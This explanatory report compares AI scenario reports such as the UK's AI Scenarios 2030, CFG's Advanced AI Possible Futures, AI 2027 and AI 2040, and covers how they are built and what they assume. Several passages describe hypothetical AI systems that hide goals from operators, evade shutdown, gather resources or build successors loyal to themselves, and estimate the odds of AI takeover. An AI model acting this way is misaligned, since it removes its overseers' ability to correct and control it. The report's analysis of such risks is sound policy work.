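# Scenario Reports for Decisionmakers on the Future of AI

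## What is a scenario report, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario report describes one or more plausible futures in detail so that readers can prepare for them or test plans against them. American defence analysts began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and large companies took up the practice around 1970. Governments now use it on subjects such as energy, security, climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five contrasting futures for the end of the decade. *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by a nonprofit research group called the AI Futures Project, tells a single detailed story with two endings. The same group's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and released in July 2026, describes how governments could slow the technology down. Only *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, though readers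 can easily mistake the other two for predictions as well.

### Scenario, forecast and plan

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI will soon do most of the work of AI research. In automated AI research, AI agents do the work that leads to better AI. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario project for policymakers, counts AI research as automated once agents can speed up the entire research and development process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Given this threshold, an analyst could answer the government's question in several ways.

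A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can later prove it right or wrong. An example, with an invented number, is "There is a 30 per cent chance that agents will reach the threefold threshold by the end of 2030." In January 2031 somebody can check whether they did. That single outcome will not settle whether 30 per cent was a good estimate, but anyone can score the record of a forecaster who makes a few hundred such statements.

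A scenario is a story about what could happen. For example, in 2028 a leading company lets its AI agents run its experiments. New models start to arrive every six weeks, and the government's safety testers are still writing up one model when the next comes out. A rival country guesses what has happened and spends heavily on its own laboratories. This story can be useful even if nobody thinks it likely, because an official who reads it may notice that the testing budget assumes two new models a year.

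A plan is a set of steps that someone intends to take. A government might plan, for example, to hire forty more testers by 2028 and to require companies to give notice when agents run most of their experiments. It controls those steps, at least in principle, but not the events in the forecast or the story.

Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tested this by searching the literature for "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words used in them. The definitions agreed more than the complaints had suggested. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story or narrative description of the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set whose members differ meaningfully from one another.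 Most of the literature they searched came from one school of practice, which grew up around the oil company Shell, so part of the agreement reflects that school's shared views. Requiring a set also suits AI scenarios poorly, since on a strict reading *AI 2027* barely qualifies because it is one story with two endings.

A "plausible" scenario is one that could happen, though readers may easily take the word to mean that it probably will. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which presents software that generates scenarios, uses the word in the first sense, as is usual in the field. Each step that a writer adds to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. With twenty steps, the chance is about 1 per cent. This matters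 a good deal if the story is offered as a prediction, but hardly at all if it is meant to test a plan, because the test needs only a future that is possible, consistent and relevant to the decision.

### Deep uncertainty

The textbook way to choose a policy is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and pick the action with the highest sum of *p* × *v*. Deep uncertainty means that the people involved cannot calculate that sum. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute where scenario writing began, applies the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in the system affect one another, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The Government Office for Science also includes cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

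In AI, people disagree about how the system works even where the data are good. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. In the figures that the Government Office for Science quotes, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months. If the trend continued for another 23 months, the length would reach 2,160 hours, more than most people work in a year. But the trend cannot settle what else will happen, and the office cautions that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they think automated research will accelerate itself and lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms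 the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, or that shortages of computing power and data will hold it back.

For other questions, there is no chart. One example is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of the main uncertainties in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is whether anyone will find a method that reliably prevents this "even at capability levels where humans can no longer provide accurate feedback". An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from a long record of houses, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems too capable for people to check. Experts who estimate the probability of misalignment are therefore drawing on theory and on evidence from weaker systems.

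People can also disagree because their values differ. In one of the Government Office for Science's futures, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, meaning that they check or approve an AI system's actions before it takes them. Many new roles appear and the economy booms. In another, AI does most tasks without those checks, many workers lose their jobs and much of the profit goes abroad. Two ministries could agree on every fact about that second economy and still disagree about how much growth would make up for the lost jobs and profit.

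The office also holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve this sort of uncertainty, unlike risk, which slightly overstates the case. Data do narrow some of these questions, and anyone can write down a probability, but officials often lack one that everyone who must act on it would accept. RAND's remedy is to look for a policy that performs tolerably well across many different futures, rather than the one that is best on a single estimate. This requires someone to describe those futures first.

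### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn was writing scenarios about nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn described alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", an old film term that Hollywood had replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting.

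*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. Kahn thought scenarios were useful because they force analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and because they can substitute for case histories when there are few real ones. He replied to critics who thought scenarios were divorced from reality that a scenario is not a predictive device, and that nobody can be so sure what is divorced from a reality not yet known. This reply is fair, but it makes a scenario hard to fault. The remaining test was plausibility, and Kahn admitted that plausibility is often difficult to judge and that real events regularly seem implausible.

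In the 1960s two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, came to Kahn to see whether the method would work for business. Millett points out that Kahn's scenarios were paths from the present, whereas Wilson and Wack described alternative end states and cared less about the steps in between. Wilson's team attached probabilities to its scenarios, but Wack's team, like Kahn, refused to. AI scenarios still differ in whether they focus on the path or the end state. *AI 2027* follows events step by step, while *AI Scenarios 2030* concentrates on where things stand in 2030.

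*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough to be trusted. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which works for years and then fails at a major shift, when the company most needs warning. But Shell's first scenarios failed too. Wack's group in France took two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the French state would open up its oil market, and combined them into four futures. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range and was internally consistent, but top management could not act on it.

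So in 1972 the planners changed their approach. They had concluded that a disruption in oil supply was coming, and they knew that most managers expected to go on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. They therefore wrote some futures with a disruption and others without one, and worked out what the futures without one would require. They nicknamed one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. It required companies to make huge oil finds in every region at once, producing countries to run down their reserves for money they could not usefully spend, and no war or accident to create a need for spare capacity. Managers who had been comfortable with business as usual could now see what they had been assuming.

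Even so, Wack later judged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded, in an idea people still cite, that every manager makes decisions using a mental model of the world, which he called the "microcosm". Unless that model changes, the manager will keep behaving in the same way, however good the document. Wack described scenarios that left the microcosm unchanged as "like water on a stone". The planners' job was to get managers to question their picture of the business and rebuild it themselves.

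Shell's 1972 scenarios put the oil disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Harvard Business Review (2013), in a history of the Shell team, says the team's style of planning was never really about predicting the future. But according to Wack, who ran the exercise and is the main source for the story of its success, by 1973 he and his colleagues regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as "predetermined". They did not know when it would come or how steep it would be, but they were sure it would come. The most celebrated scenario exercise in business therefore had a confident forecast at its centre.

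### Three kinds of scenario

Kahn would not have accepted a prediction as a scenario, but many practitioners do. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) therefore adopts a broad definition and sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a particular target.

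*AI 2027* is a predictive scenario. It aims for accuracy and presents a "best guess" based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback, while acknowledging that it depicts one of many possible futures. It is best understood as many forecasts joined into a story, so the story as a whole can be unlikely even if each forecast is likely.

*AI Scenarios 2030* is explorative. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are not predictions, and it does not assess their likelihood. It also leaves out any new UK government policy so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues call this subtype "external" because it deals with forces beyond the user's control; their "strategic" subtype includes the user's own choices. Explorative scenarios can also be short and written by non-experts. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos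 and Helberger (2023) surveyed 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators, who each wrote a story of about 300 words imagining how generative AI might harm the news in five years' time.

*AI 2040* is a normative scenario. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though its members think it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called the new work "a wish list, a positive vision". The scenario is almost a plan, since its events are the steps that the writers want governments to take.

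Which criticisms are fair depends on the kind of scenario. A wrong date in *AI 2027* is an error. If 2030 looks like none of the five British futures, that alone proves little; they would have failed if British policy were wrecked by a future that none of them had helped anyone prepare for. Against *AI 2040*, a critic can argue that the steps would not work, that governments would never take them, or that delay is the wrong goal. But a report can mix kinds, as Börjeson and colleagues noted, and *AI 2040* includes at least one forecast, that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. A reader who thinks that date is far too early could accept every step of the plan and still see no reason to hurry.

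## How is a set of contrasting AI scenarios built?

An explorative report needs several futures that differ in ways that matter to its readers. Even five uncertainties about AI, with two possible outcomes each, produce 32 possible futures, which is more than a minister will read about. The writers therefore need a way to list the possibilities and discard most of them.

The UK government has described in some detail how it builds its scenarios. Officials wrote the first version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The revision, published in June 2026, has a similar title, *AI Scenarios 2030*.

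### From 32 futures to five

Officials combined ordinary futures workshops, where experts discuss what might change, with a more mechanical method, morphological analysis, which lists the possible combinations of outcomes across several uncertainties and removes the contradictory ones. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed as workshop participants or reviewers.

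Contrasting scenarios are built from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important to the future and highly uncertain. The Government Office for Science, for example, was fairly sure that leading models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front, so it assumed both in every scenario rather than treating them as critical uncertainties. It used desk research and workshops to list 27 smaller questions, such as how well people would understand the inner workings of models, how much computing power developers could get, and how the public would feel about AI. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.

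Each of the five questions became an axis of uncertainty running between two plausible extremes. At the low end of the capability axis, models improve gradually and respond only when a person calls on them. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive tasks, acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. At one end of the access axis, large technology companies own the models and control who uses them. At the other, start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The office admitted that two outcomes per question was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it limits the possible combinations to 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

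The team then tested every outcome against every other, looking for pairs that could not plausibly go together. Ruling out a single pair removes many futures. To take an invented example, if the team had decided that highly capable AI could not go with low use, that would have fixed two axes and left the other three free, removing 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 futures. If it had also ruled out safe AI in a world of low cooperation, that pair would have covered 8 futures too, but two of them would already have been removed for combining high capability with low use. Six more would have gone, leaving 18. The 2023 scenarios in fact include both of these combinations.

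The actual check reduced 32 possible futures to 13. The office's account of its method gives these totals but not the pairs of outcomes that were ruled out, so outsiders cannot retrace the check. Ruling out four pairs is enough to get from 32 to 13 if each pair shares an outcome with the next, so the shortlist may rest on a handful of judgements.

Experts then voted to help pick a sufficiently diverse and interesting set of five from the 13 futures. There are 1,287 possible sets, so the vote probably shaped the result more than the consistency check did, although the report describes the vote in only half a sentence. When people vote for the stories they find most interesting, the five chosen can fail to cover the full range of futures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the final set scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation, so nobody could use it to test a policy against a world where countries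 cooperated well.

In the last stage, the writers restored the detail they had stripped out by replacing the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and writing a narrative for each future. "AI Disappoints" was the slow one. Capability was middling to fairly high in both "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where a few firms were in control, and "AI 'Wild West'", where control was spread among all sorts of developers, including authoritarian states. Systems were very capable in both "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where they were openly available, and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", where they were closely held.

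### The 2026 revision

Much of this was soon out of date. By 2026 chatbots had given way to agents, investment had soared, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and the US government had shifted its focus from safety to growth. The Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence and all the stories but mostly kept the framework. It split job losses from the uncertainty about adoption, making six uncertainties in all, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. It also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability uncertainty and renamed several others, changing "safety" to "security", for example.

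Six axes with two options each would allow 64 combinations, but the office does not describe a second round of elimination. Four of the five scenarios are based on those of 2023, and Augmented Growth is new. The current set was therefore considerably influenced by a vote that experts took before most of the evidence in it existed.

Each axis now runs from 1 to 5, with ends defined relative to the present. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. Scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable. The old low end for capability, where systems only respond when asked, became obsolete within three years. A high score is not always good, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

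The office groups the scenarios into three capability trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. Their capability scores are 1, 3 and 5, respectively.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected |
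| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress slows, but capable models are everywhere and so is misuse |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and workers benefit |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI is equally capable, but replaces workers, and the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides its own goals |

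(These scores come from the headings of the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, which looks like a slip.)

Two pairs of scenarios each share the same technology, which is the most useful feature of this design. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. In Slow Burn, legal worries, unreliability and public opposition slow its adoption, so companies take it up about as fast as factories took up electricity in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, and so do criminals, who can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks.

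The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also start from the same AI, which can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, most firms use it to produce more instead of cutting staff. Pay rises and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, only half the workers who lose their jobs find new ones, and the fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought. An official who compares them can see that technology alone does not determine what happens to jobs.

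Take-Off is not paired with another scenario. In it, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system has picked up goals in training that it hides from its operators. Unemployment is at least as bad as in Transformation Economy, but the economy grows fast because spending by wealthy owners and an investment boom make up for lost wages. The two scenarios thus rest on opposite assumptions about who keeps spending, which a finance ministry might want to examine before using either.

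### What the UK scenarios assume

The rule against including new UK government policy leaves officials free to test their own, but it also makes the scenarios gloomier. Most experts the Government Office for Science consulted in 2023 thought a good outcome would need government intervention, so it chose not to write a largely benign scenario. It conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible. The 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario partly for balance.

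That addition comes close to breaking the rule. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so in this scenario it has apparently already signed up to the standards. An official therefore can't easily use the scenario to test whether the UK should do so.

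Because the office gives no likelihoods either, a reader cannot tell from the report whether Take-Off deserves as much preparation as Slow Burn.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges several other limits. The six uncertainties concern technology and politics, so the scenarios cover loneliness, education, inequality and job quality only where the writers could fit them in. Shortages of computing power, data and energy might matter more than they do in the scenarios. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led governments to intervene, but the scenarios cannot show this because they exclude intervention.

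The assumption most likely to mislead is that higher capability brings higher adoption. The office reasons that more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust, so all three scenarios with capability at 3 or above have adoption at 4 or 5. Yet it acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if laws, habits or restricted access got in the way, and its own evidence supports this possibility. After three years of dramatic technical progress, only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. A department that relied on these scenarios to plan for mass retraining could find that few workers had been displaced even though AI had become very capable.

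### Other ways to build a set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank behind *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, used morphological analysis on a larger scale. It listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine, trying to keep those nine as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped some factors as "upstream", such as a global economic crisis, which matters mainly through its effect on AI funding, and others as "downstream", such as job loss, which depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

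Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definition precise enough to check. A "multilateral AI safety agreement", for example, needs a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, that restricts the development of the most powerful models. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. CFG tested pairs and triplets of answers instead of whole futures, which saves effort because there are only 144 possible pairs. Working in pairs would save nothing with the UK's original five axes, which give 40 pairs and 32 futures. The four exclusions that CFG lists reduce the 512 combinations to 210. As in the UK, the team did most of the narrowing by judgement. It grouped similar futures and asked which groups a policymaker could not do without, which left about ten.

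Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, reviewed CFG's drafts. By contrast, the UK office's advisers in 2026 included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. CFG substantially changed at least one scenario in response to its reviewers. It had assumed that an arms race between states would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was just as possible, so CFG wrote both endings.

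CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by two main variables: whether AI progress stays gradual or becomes fast through automated research, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. Each of the five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) splits into two endings, for a total of ten. Two variables with two values each give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination and differ in other ways.

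The split endings show the point at which a future could go either way, which the UK set cannot do. In Plateau, AI progress is running out by early 2027, and a company called FrontierAI gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and society gets several quiet years to make good use of the AI it already has. In the other, the gamble works. A rival releases a similar model openly, researchers break its safeguards, and ransomware cripples retailers and local governments. The two stories are identical until the middle of 2027, so a reader knows what to watch for. The UK scenarios focus on 2030 itself and give less detail on how the world got there.

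*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios that differ only in AI capability, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. This working paper from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on published research, interviews with experts and extrapolation from past trends, and assigns no probabilities. For each scenario it estimates how well AI will do in nine areas, from language and creativity to physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 means human-level performance. The best systems of late 2024 were at 2 or 3 in all nine. Eight variants, with names such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", give AI a less even mix of strengths.

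A fixed standard has an advantage over the UK's relative one, because a 4 will mean the same thing in later editions. The paper also considers a stall, which the UK set leaves out. However, its evidence ends in October 2025, so the stall is a plateau at roughly that month's level, and leading systems are already well past it. The bigger limitation is that the paper treats politics and economics only as influences on the pace of progress. A labour ministry can learn from it what AI might be able to do in 2030, but must work out who would own it, who would use it and who would lose a job.

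Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight body, built the four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026) from 20 insights about the future of AI that its staff had already published. It used no stated axes and no scores. The scenarios cover AI in everyday life, AI as companion, unreliable AI and AI at work, and the report presents much of them through comics, letters and mock screens set around 2035. For example, a mother reads on a school dashboard that her son fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates and has just taken a 14-minute bathroom break. A tenant with good credit cannot find a flat because landlords share software that has marked her down for "frequent nightly visitors" when her brother comes to babysit.

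Someone who drafts privacy or housing law will see at once from these details what the problem would be, which a score could not show. Each scenario also comes with a list of policy implications. But the four scenarios are closer to themes than to alternatives, because all of them could come true together. A government that tested a plan against all four might only be testing it against a single future in which they all happen.

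### Who picks the axes?

Each set depends on an early decision about which questions count, and equally well-informed people make it differently. Job loss is the clearest example. CFG dropped it because it follows from other factors, while the Government Office for Science made it a separate axis three years after its first attempt. In its glossary, the office asks for axes that are independent of each other. By that standard CFG is right, because displacement depends on how capable, secure and widely used AI is, according to the office's own evidence. But the UK scenarios have to serve every department, including those that run welfare and employment policy, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would be hard to tell apart without that axis. For this kind of report, usefulness to the reader seems a better reason for choosing an axis than independence from the other axes, although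 the number of combinations then overstates how many distinct futures there are.

The people who make these choices also overlap more than the list of organisations suggests. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios and was among the outside experts for the UK revision. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advised both CFG and the UK office. Members of the AI Futures Project reviewed CFG's drafts, and CFG used that group's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. The UK and OECD scenarios in which progress "continues" are also similar, with AI in both completing tasks that would take a person about a month, within bounds that humans set. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and is no reflection on the experts, but an official should not treat agreement between the reports as several independent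 opinions.

Members of the public joined the process late, if at all. In 2023 the Government Office for Science hired a research company, Thinks, to ask members of the public about the five scenarios. Participants ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The office admitted that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. It already had the scenarios by then, so participants could react to them but had no say in the questions that produced them. If participants had chosen the axes, they might have included something like the Canadian concerns about privacy or about getting a wrong decision corrected.

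### What gets lost

A consistency check should remove only what cannot happen, but in practice it also removes what the checkers find unlikely or uninteresting. Kahn warned that real events regularly seem implausible, and his warning matters here because each pair that a team strikes out removes a quarter of all the futures.

CFG has published its exclusions, so readers can see how they might go wrong. One rules out futures in which nobody has automated AI research and nobody has a reliable method of preventing misalignment. Taken literally, this rules out the world as it was when CFG was writing. CFG presumably meant that misalignment would matter less in such a future because AI would be less capable. But in the UK's Open Frontier scenario, where AI speeds up research without fully automating it, operators lose control of misaligned systems, which gather resources and evade shutdown. Unless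 the speed-up in that scenario reaches CFG's threefold threshold, CFG discarded a combination that the UK team presented as a serious danger.

CFG also ruled out scenarios in which, without an international agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But both can be true if the front-runner is Chinese, so CFG excluded a future in which China leads by a year, which Western governments would surely want to think about. CFG excluded an arms race without automated research as well, on the ground that governments would not make AI such a priority until research had begun to accelerate. Yet governments can race towards a technology because they expect it.

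CFG left out a future that it considered plausible, in which powerful models are openly available but there is no large-scale misuse. It considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is a reasonable way to save space, but it removes the case that supporters of open models would most like governments to consider. A reader who did not know about the omission might conclude that openness always ends badly.

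The UK office probably didn't publish every pair it considered, but its scores show some of the combinations it has dropped. In 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use, while "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The 2026 team merged the two into Take-Off, which scores 2 for access, 4 for adoption and 1 for security. The merger made sense because both stories dealt with AI that nobody could fully control. But the current set has no future with extremely capable AI that anyone can download, none in which such AI spreads slowly, and none in which it is reasonably safe. Officials working on rules for open models can therefore no longer test them against the most demanding case, and those planning for superhuman AI that behaves well have no scenario to work from.

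Any five scenarios would leave gaps like these, because six axes with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. The scores help readers find the gaps. A department can use the table to look for the combination that would hurt it most and, if no scenario covers it, write one. The Canadian scenarios are more vivid, but they have no axes, so their readers have no such table to search.

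## How is a single detailed AI scenario written?

The British and European teams began by choosing their uncertainties and wrote their stories last. The AI Futures Project instead starts from the present and repeatedly asks what would happen next. It has used this method in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

### How the group wrote "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* has five authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They had no particular ending in mind, and the scenario ended in disaster. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts.

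Writing in chronological order helps keep the story consistent, because a company can use only the chips it has already bought, and a rival can react only to what it already knows. The early chapters rely on trends. In late 2025 a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. Training its Agent-1 model takes 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In its notes to the story, the AI Futures Project estimates that OpenBrain could train one of its planned models in 150 days, and refers readers to a supplement on computing power, so a reader who doubts a date can look up the assumptions behind it. Other supplements cover questions such as what goals future AI agents will have.

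Trends are little help in predicting how people will react, so the authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In these war games, each player acts as a government, a company or some other actor and pursues its interests. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts.

A game can suggest how Beijing would respond to an American breakthrough, but it isn't evidence that the breakthrough will happen. The authors called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Kokotajlo's median on publication was 2028 and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Most of them therefore expected events to move more slowly than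 in their story, and so far events have.

### From coding agents to the branch point

The story depends on a feedback loop in which AI that is good at coding speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In 2025 agents bungle everyday errands, but coding agents start to work like employees who take instructions by message and make large changes on their own. OpenBrain then uses each model to help build the next. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which makes it harder for OpenBrain to slow down safely. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that speeds up the company's research fiftyfold, so a year's progress takes about a week.

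The story splits when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain is not sure that Agent-4 shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would slow OpenBrain's research and give DeepCent the lead.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people, and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) summarises it, the United States pools its computing power and outside researchers join the project. To catch misalignment as it appears, OpenBrain switches to systems whose written reasoning people can follow. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned but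 weaker, and the United States offers it resources in space in return for cooperation.

The second ending, the slowdown, is hopeful only compared with the first. The AI Futures Project later described the first as extinction and the second as "irreversible concentration of power". The slowdown ending also assumes that Agent-4 lets people shut it down. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Both changes are plausible, and with either one the decision might no longer be OpenBrain's to make.

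### "AI 2040" and its five plans

Some critics said *AI 2027* offered governments no practical way forward, and the same group wrote *AI 2040* in response. Thomas Larsen, who had also worked on the first scenario, started the project and had the final say over its content. The main text is 90 pages long and has more than a dozen supplements. The group moved the date when AI research would become fully automated if no one intervened from 2027 to 2030, partly to spread their scenarios across the range of dates they thought possible.

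In 2029 the American president proposes an end to the race and China accepts. Neither side trusts the other, so the first steps are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop, but companies can keep serving customers with existing models. Devices fitted in the data centres confirm that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

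Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is to gain time by avoiding sudden leaps in capability. The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that many companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to keep progress reversible in case the deal breaks down.

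In *Introducing Plan A*, AI matches the top human experts in every field in 2035. Governments then stop making it more capable and use it to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. Safety in this period depends mainly on keeping the systems in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the limits, control of institutions passes to AI systems that people now trust, and work towards superintelligence resumes.

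The authors contrast this plan with the other main ways the United States could respond. Hamamoto has collected their estimates for each.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
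| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

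(Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated the times and the chances of avoiding a takeover. The odds in the last column are the range across five authors.)

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. All five authors who gave odds think Plan D, roughly the present course, is the most likely. Under Plan D, AI research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030 and, a year later, at 10,000 times today's speed. Plan B could lead to war. In Plan C, talks with China fail because the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

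The choice between Plan A and Plan S, a shutdown, is closer. The authors say that a shutdown might be better than their own plan, but they expect it to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then restart with less safety research done, because researchers would have had only weaker AI to study and to help them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, disagrees. In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. On this view, the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

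### What the authors recommend and what they predict

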